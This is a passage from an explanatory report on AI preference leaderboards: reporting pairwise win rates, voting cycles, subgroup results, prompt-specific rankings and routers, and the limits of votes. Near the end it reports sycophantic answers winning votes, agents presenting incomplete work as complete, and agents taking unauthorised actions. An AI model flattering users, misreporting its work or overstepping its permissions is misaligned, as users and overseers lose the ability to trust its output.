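Nobody has to use their least favourite model, whichever two the company offers. All three shortlists also meet the local stability standard in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, because the model left out is never the favourite of more than half the voters. Since every shortlist passes both tests, the company should offer A and B, the pair that gives the most people their favourite.

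### A public claim that one model beats another

The best evidence for a claim about two models is the votes between them. With 1,000 such votes, a fair claim would be: "A won 65% of votes against B (95% interval 62–68%). B-first voters, who were 35% of the sample, preferred B."

This claim doesn't depend on C or on a voting rule. It does depend on the mix of voters, but A would keep its lead until half of them ranked B first. C's 60% win rate against A contradicts the separate claim that A is the best model.

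The publisher should call a group's result a reversal only if its interval excludes 50%. The earlier group that gave A 10 of its 25 votes doesn't meet this standard. The publisher should also state how many groups it checked.

### What a reader needs to check a ranking

Each item in the next table prevents a particular misleading claim. Most of the claims would be literally true.

| What to publish | Misleading claim without it | Missing fact |
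|---|---|---|
| Who voted | "Users prefer B" | 35% of these voters were B-first; the earlier population weights put C first |
| Votes per pair and group | "Older users prefer B to A, 60% to 40%" | Only 25 older users voted on that pair |
| Win rate for every pair | "B is rated 12 points above A" | A won 65% of the votes between them |
| Groups and their weights | "A is first when every group counts equally" | The publisher had split the A-first voters into two groups |
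| Treatment of ties | "People prefer A to B, 60% to 40%" | Of 1,000 voters, 420 chose A, 280 chose B and 300 chose a tie |
| Cycle test | "The order is A, B, C" | C beats A with 60% |
| Switch points | "B is the clear winner" | A takes the lead if the B-first share falls from 35% to below 33.3% |

If the cycle test finds nothing, the publisher should add how large a cycle it could have detected.

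The publisher should also say whether it adjusted the scores for style. Compar:IA, the French government's voting site, adjusts for length and formatting by default. In the live ranking that Zilinskas and colleagues checked on 27 July 2026, removing the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from first to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to second. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which is sensible because nobody has shown which one better measures quality.

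### What leaderboards report in late 2026

Arena divides its results mainly by what people ask. In November 2025 it added an Expert ranking, based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and eight occupational rankings, such as Medicine & Healthcare. Arena sorts prompts, not voters, into these occupations, so a patient's question can count alongside a doctor's. A hospital can use the medical ranking as evidence of which models voters prefer for medical questions, but not of which models doctors prefer.

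Arena used to print tied ranks. It now counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but that definition is too loose. Suppose one model's score interval runs from 1,520 to 1,530 points, a second's from 1,500 to 1,509, and three others' from 1,505 to 1,525. The first model's rank spread is 1 to 4 and the second's is 2 to 5, so they count as tied even though the first model's interval is entirely above the second's. The votes between two models, or at least their scores and intervals, are a better basis for comparing them.

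Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, and says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the method, but they can't reproduce the current scores without the remaining votes. In 2025, critics argued that private testing on Arena favoured large companies, which could try many versions of a model and publish only the best. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company could do this, and that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and faded as new votes arrived.

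SEAL Showdown, run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, reports separate results for different groups of voters. At its launch in September 2025, Scale AI announced rankings by country, education, age and language, with profession to follow. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid, but get free access to expensive models. They are still volunteers, although Scale AI knows more about them than Arena does about its visitors.

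In spring 2026, Scale AI's Showdown ranking had four models tied for first and a version of GPT-5.5 dated 23 April next, in third. This is probably because a model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, and only two of the four leaders were clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. Arena avoids this confusion by giving each model a unique rank, but this makes the order of nearly tied models look more certain than it is.

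HUMAINE has the most detailed demographic results of these leaderboards. Prolific also sorts HUMAINE's models into statistical tiers so that readers don't take small differences in rank too seriously. Compar:IA's ranking has been public since November 2025. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the platform, calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive" because they depend on the prompts, the users and who chooses to take part.

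### Rankings for a single prompt

A stable ranking for a rare category of prompts requires many votes overall. For example, only 0.6% of Arena prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes needed would take 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, instead trained a language model to produce a Bradley-Terry score for every AI model on a given prompt. This model learned from up to 1.5 million Arena votes, so its scores for one prompt draw on votes for similar prompts.

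On 41,507 held-out votes, these prompt-specific scores predicted people's choices much better than the overall ranking did. A company can also combine the scores over its own prompts to rank the models. In tests on Chinese and maths prompts, combining scores over 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking close to one fitted to thousands of votes.

Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. They tested four versions on Arena in January 2025, and all four scored higher than the best single model available to them. The best version scored 1,389 and that model scored 1,364, which implies a 54% win rate for the router. Choosing the best of four slightly exaggerates this gain, and the researchers suspect that the best version's lead over the other three is due to chance. Fradkin and colleagues' router, which also chose a model from the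 prompt alone, won only 50% of the time in their simulations. A company should therefore test a router on its own users before relying on it.

Prompt-specific rankings can remove a cycle if differences between prompts caused it. If the three orders in the running example come from prompts about code, advice and stories, the method can recommend A for code, B for advice and C for stories. But if the orders come from three groups of people who ask the same questions, every prompt produces the same cycle. The method would still give one order for each prompt, because it assumes that Bradley-Terry holds within each prompt.

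When choosing a model, information about the user can matter more than the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a router that chose from all ten models' answers to each prompt. Its choices won 54% of votes against Gemini when it used only the prompt and the answers, and 65% when it also used the user's tastes. Such a router would be expensive to run because all ten models must answer every request.

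### The case for one global ranking

A single ranking is easy to read and suits people who don't know which group's tastes they share. It is also more precise because it pools all the groups' votes. With 1,000 votes on a pair of models, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Splitting those votes equally among ten groups raises it to about 10 points per group, which is larger than many of the differences between groups.

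A single ranking also makes it harder for companies to advertise only the results from a group that favours their model. Suppose ten models are equally good and a leaderboard reports results for 22 separate groups. Each model has a 90% chance of coming first in at least one group by luck. Its maker could then advertise it as, for example, "first among users aged 18 to 34".

These are good reasons to publish a global ranking first, especially as evidence of large differences between groups is still limited, but not to publish only that ranking. In the earlier example with two age groups, A wins overall but loses among older people, so a company with older customers that relied on the global ranking would choose the wrong model. The publisher can limit cherry-picking by reporting the same short list of groups every time, including those that agree with the overall result.

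### What votes can't show about accuracy and safety

Voters do reward accuracy, but not by much once an answer is mostly right. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score the accuracy of each Arena answer from 0 to 10. They estimate that an average user would choose an answer scoring 10 over an otherwise similar one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one would win 60% of the time, so extra length could outweigh the lost accuracy. (HUMAINE's voters didn't reward length, so this may depend on the platform.)

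The researchers also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure is less certain because it assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, and because the AI judge's mistakes could make voters look indifferent to accuracy.

People may also fail to notice errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a small sample of answers that people had compared. Of the 12 that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented titles attributed to real authors. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but an ordinary voter would have little chance of catching such errors without looking up the claims.

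Flattery also helps an answer win votes. In HUMAINE, an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic had 12% higher odds of winning after Prolific adjusted for which models wrote the answers, which is a win rate of about 53% between two otherwise equal answers. Answers that expressed appropriate uncertainty did slightly worse than overconfident ones. AI judges scored these qualities, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

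Prolific also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half on preference. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that models with extended thinking didn't consistently beat versions without it. The extra reasoning may add little to answers to everyday questions, or it may correct errors that voters don't notice, and votes alone can't show which explanation is right.

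A model's place in a preference ranking is still some evidence of its ability. Across 38 models, Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. After adjusting for formatting, the correlation was 0.70. But a company that needs accurate answers should test accuracy directly.

Votes are even less informative about safety, as HUMAINE's many ties on that question suggest. Rare failures barely affect a score. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, its win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if every voter who sees the answer rejects it. Voters can also favor unsafe answers, since someone who wants help with a scam will prefer the model that provides it.

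The problem grows when models carry out long tasks, because the user may not see what went wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. Its agent leaderboard launched in June 2026 with measures such as whether users confirm that a task succeeded, whether the agent follows corrections and how it recovers from errors. The leaderboard doesn't use pairwise votes. In October, Arena added a separate index for failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of completion.

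A company should therefore test models for accuracy and safety first, then use votes to choose among those that pass. In the running example, this can also settle the cycle, because only one pair remains if a model fails. The company should then use the votes on that pair rather than the original ranking. For example, if C fails, the company should choose A because it won the vote against B, even though Bradley-Terry ranked B first.
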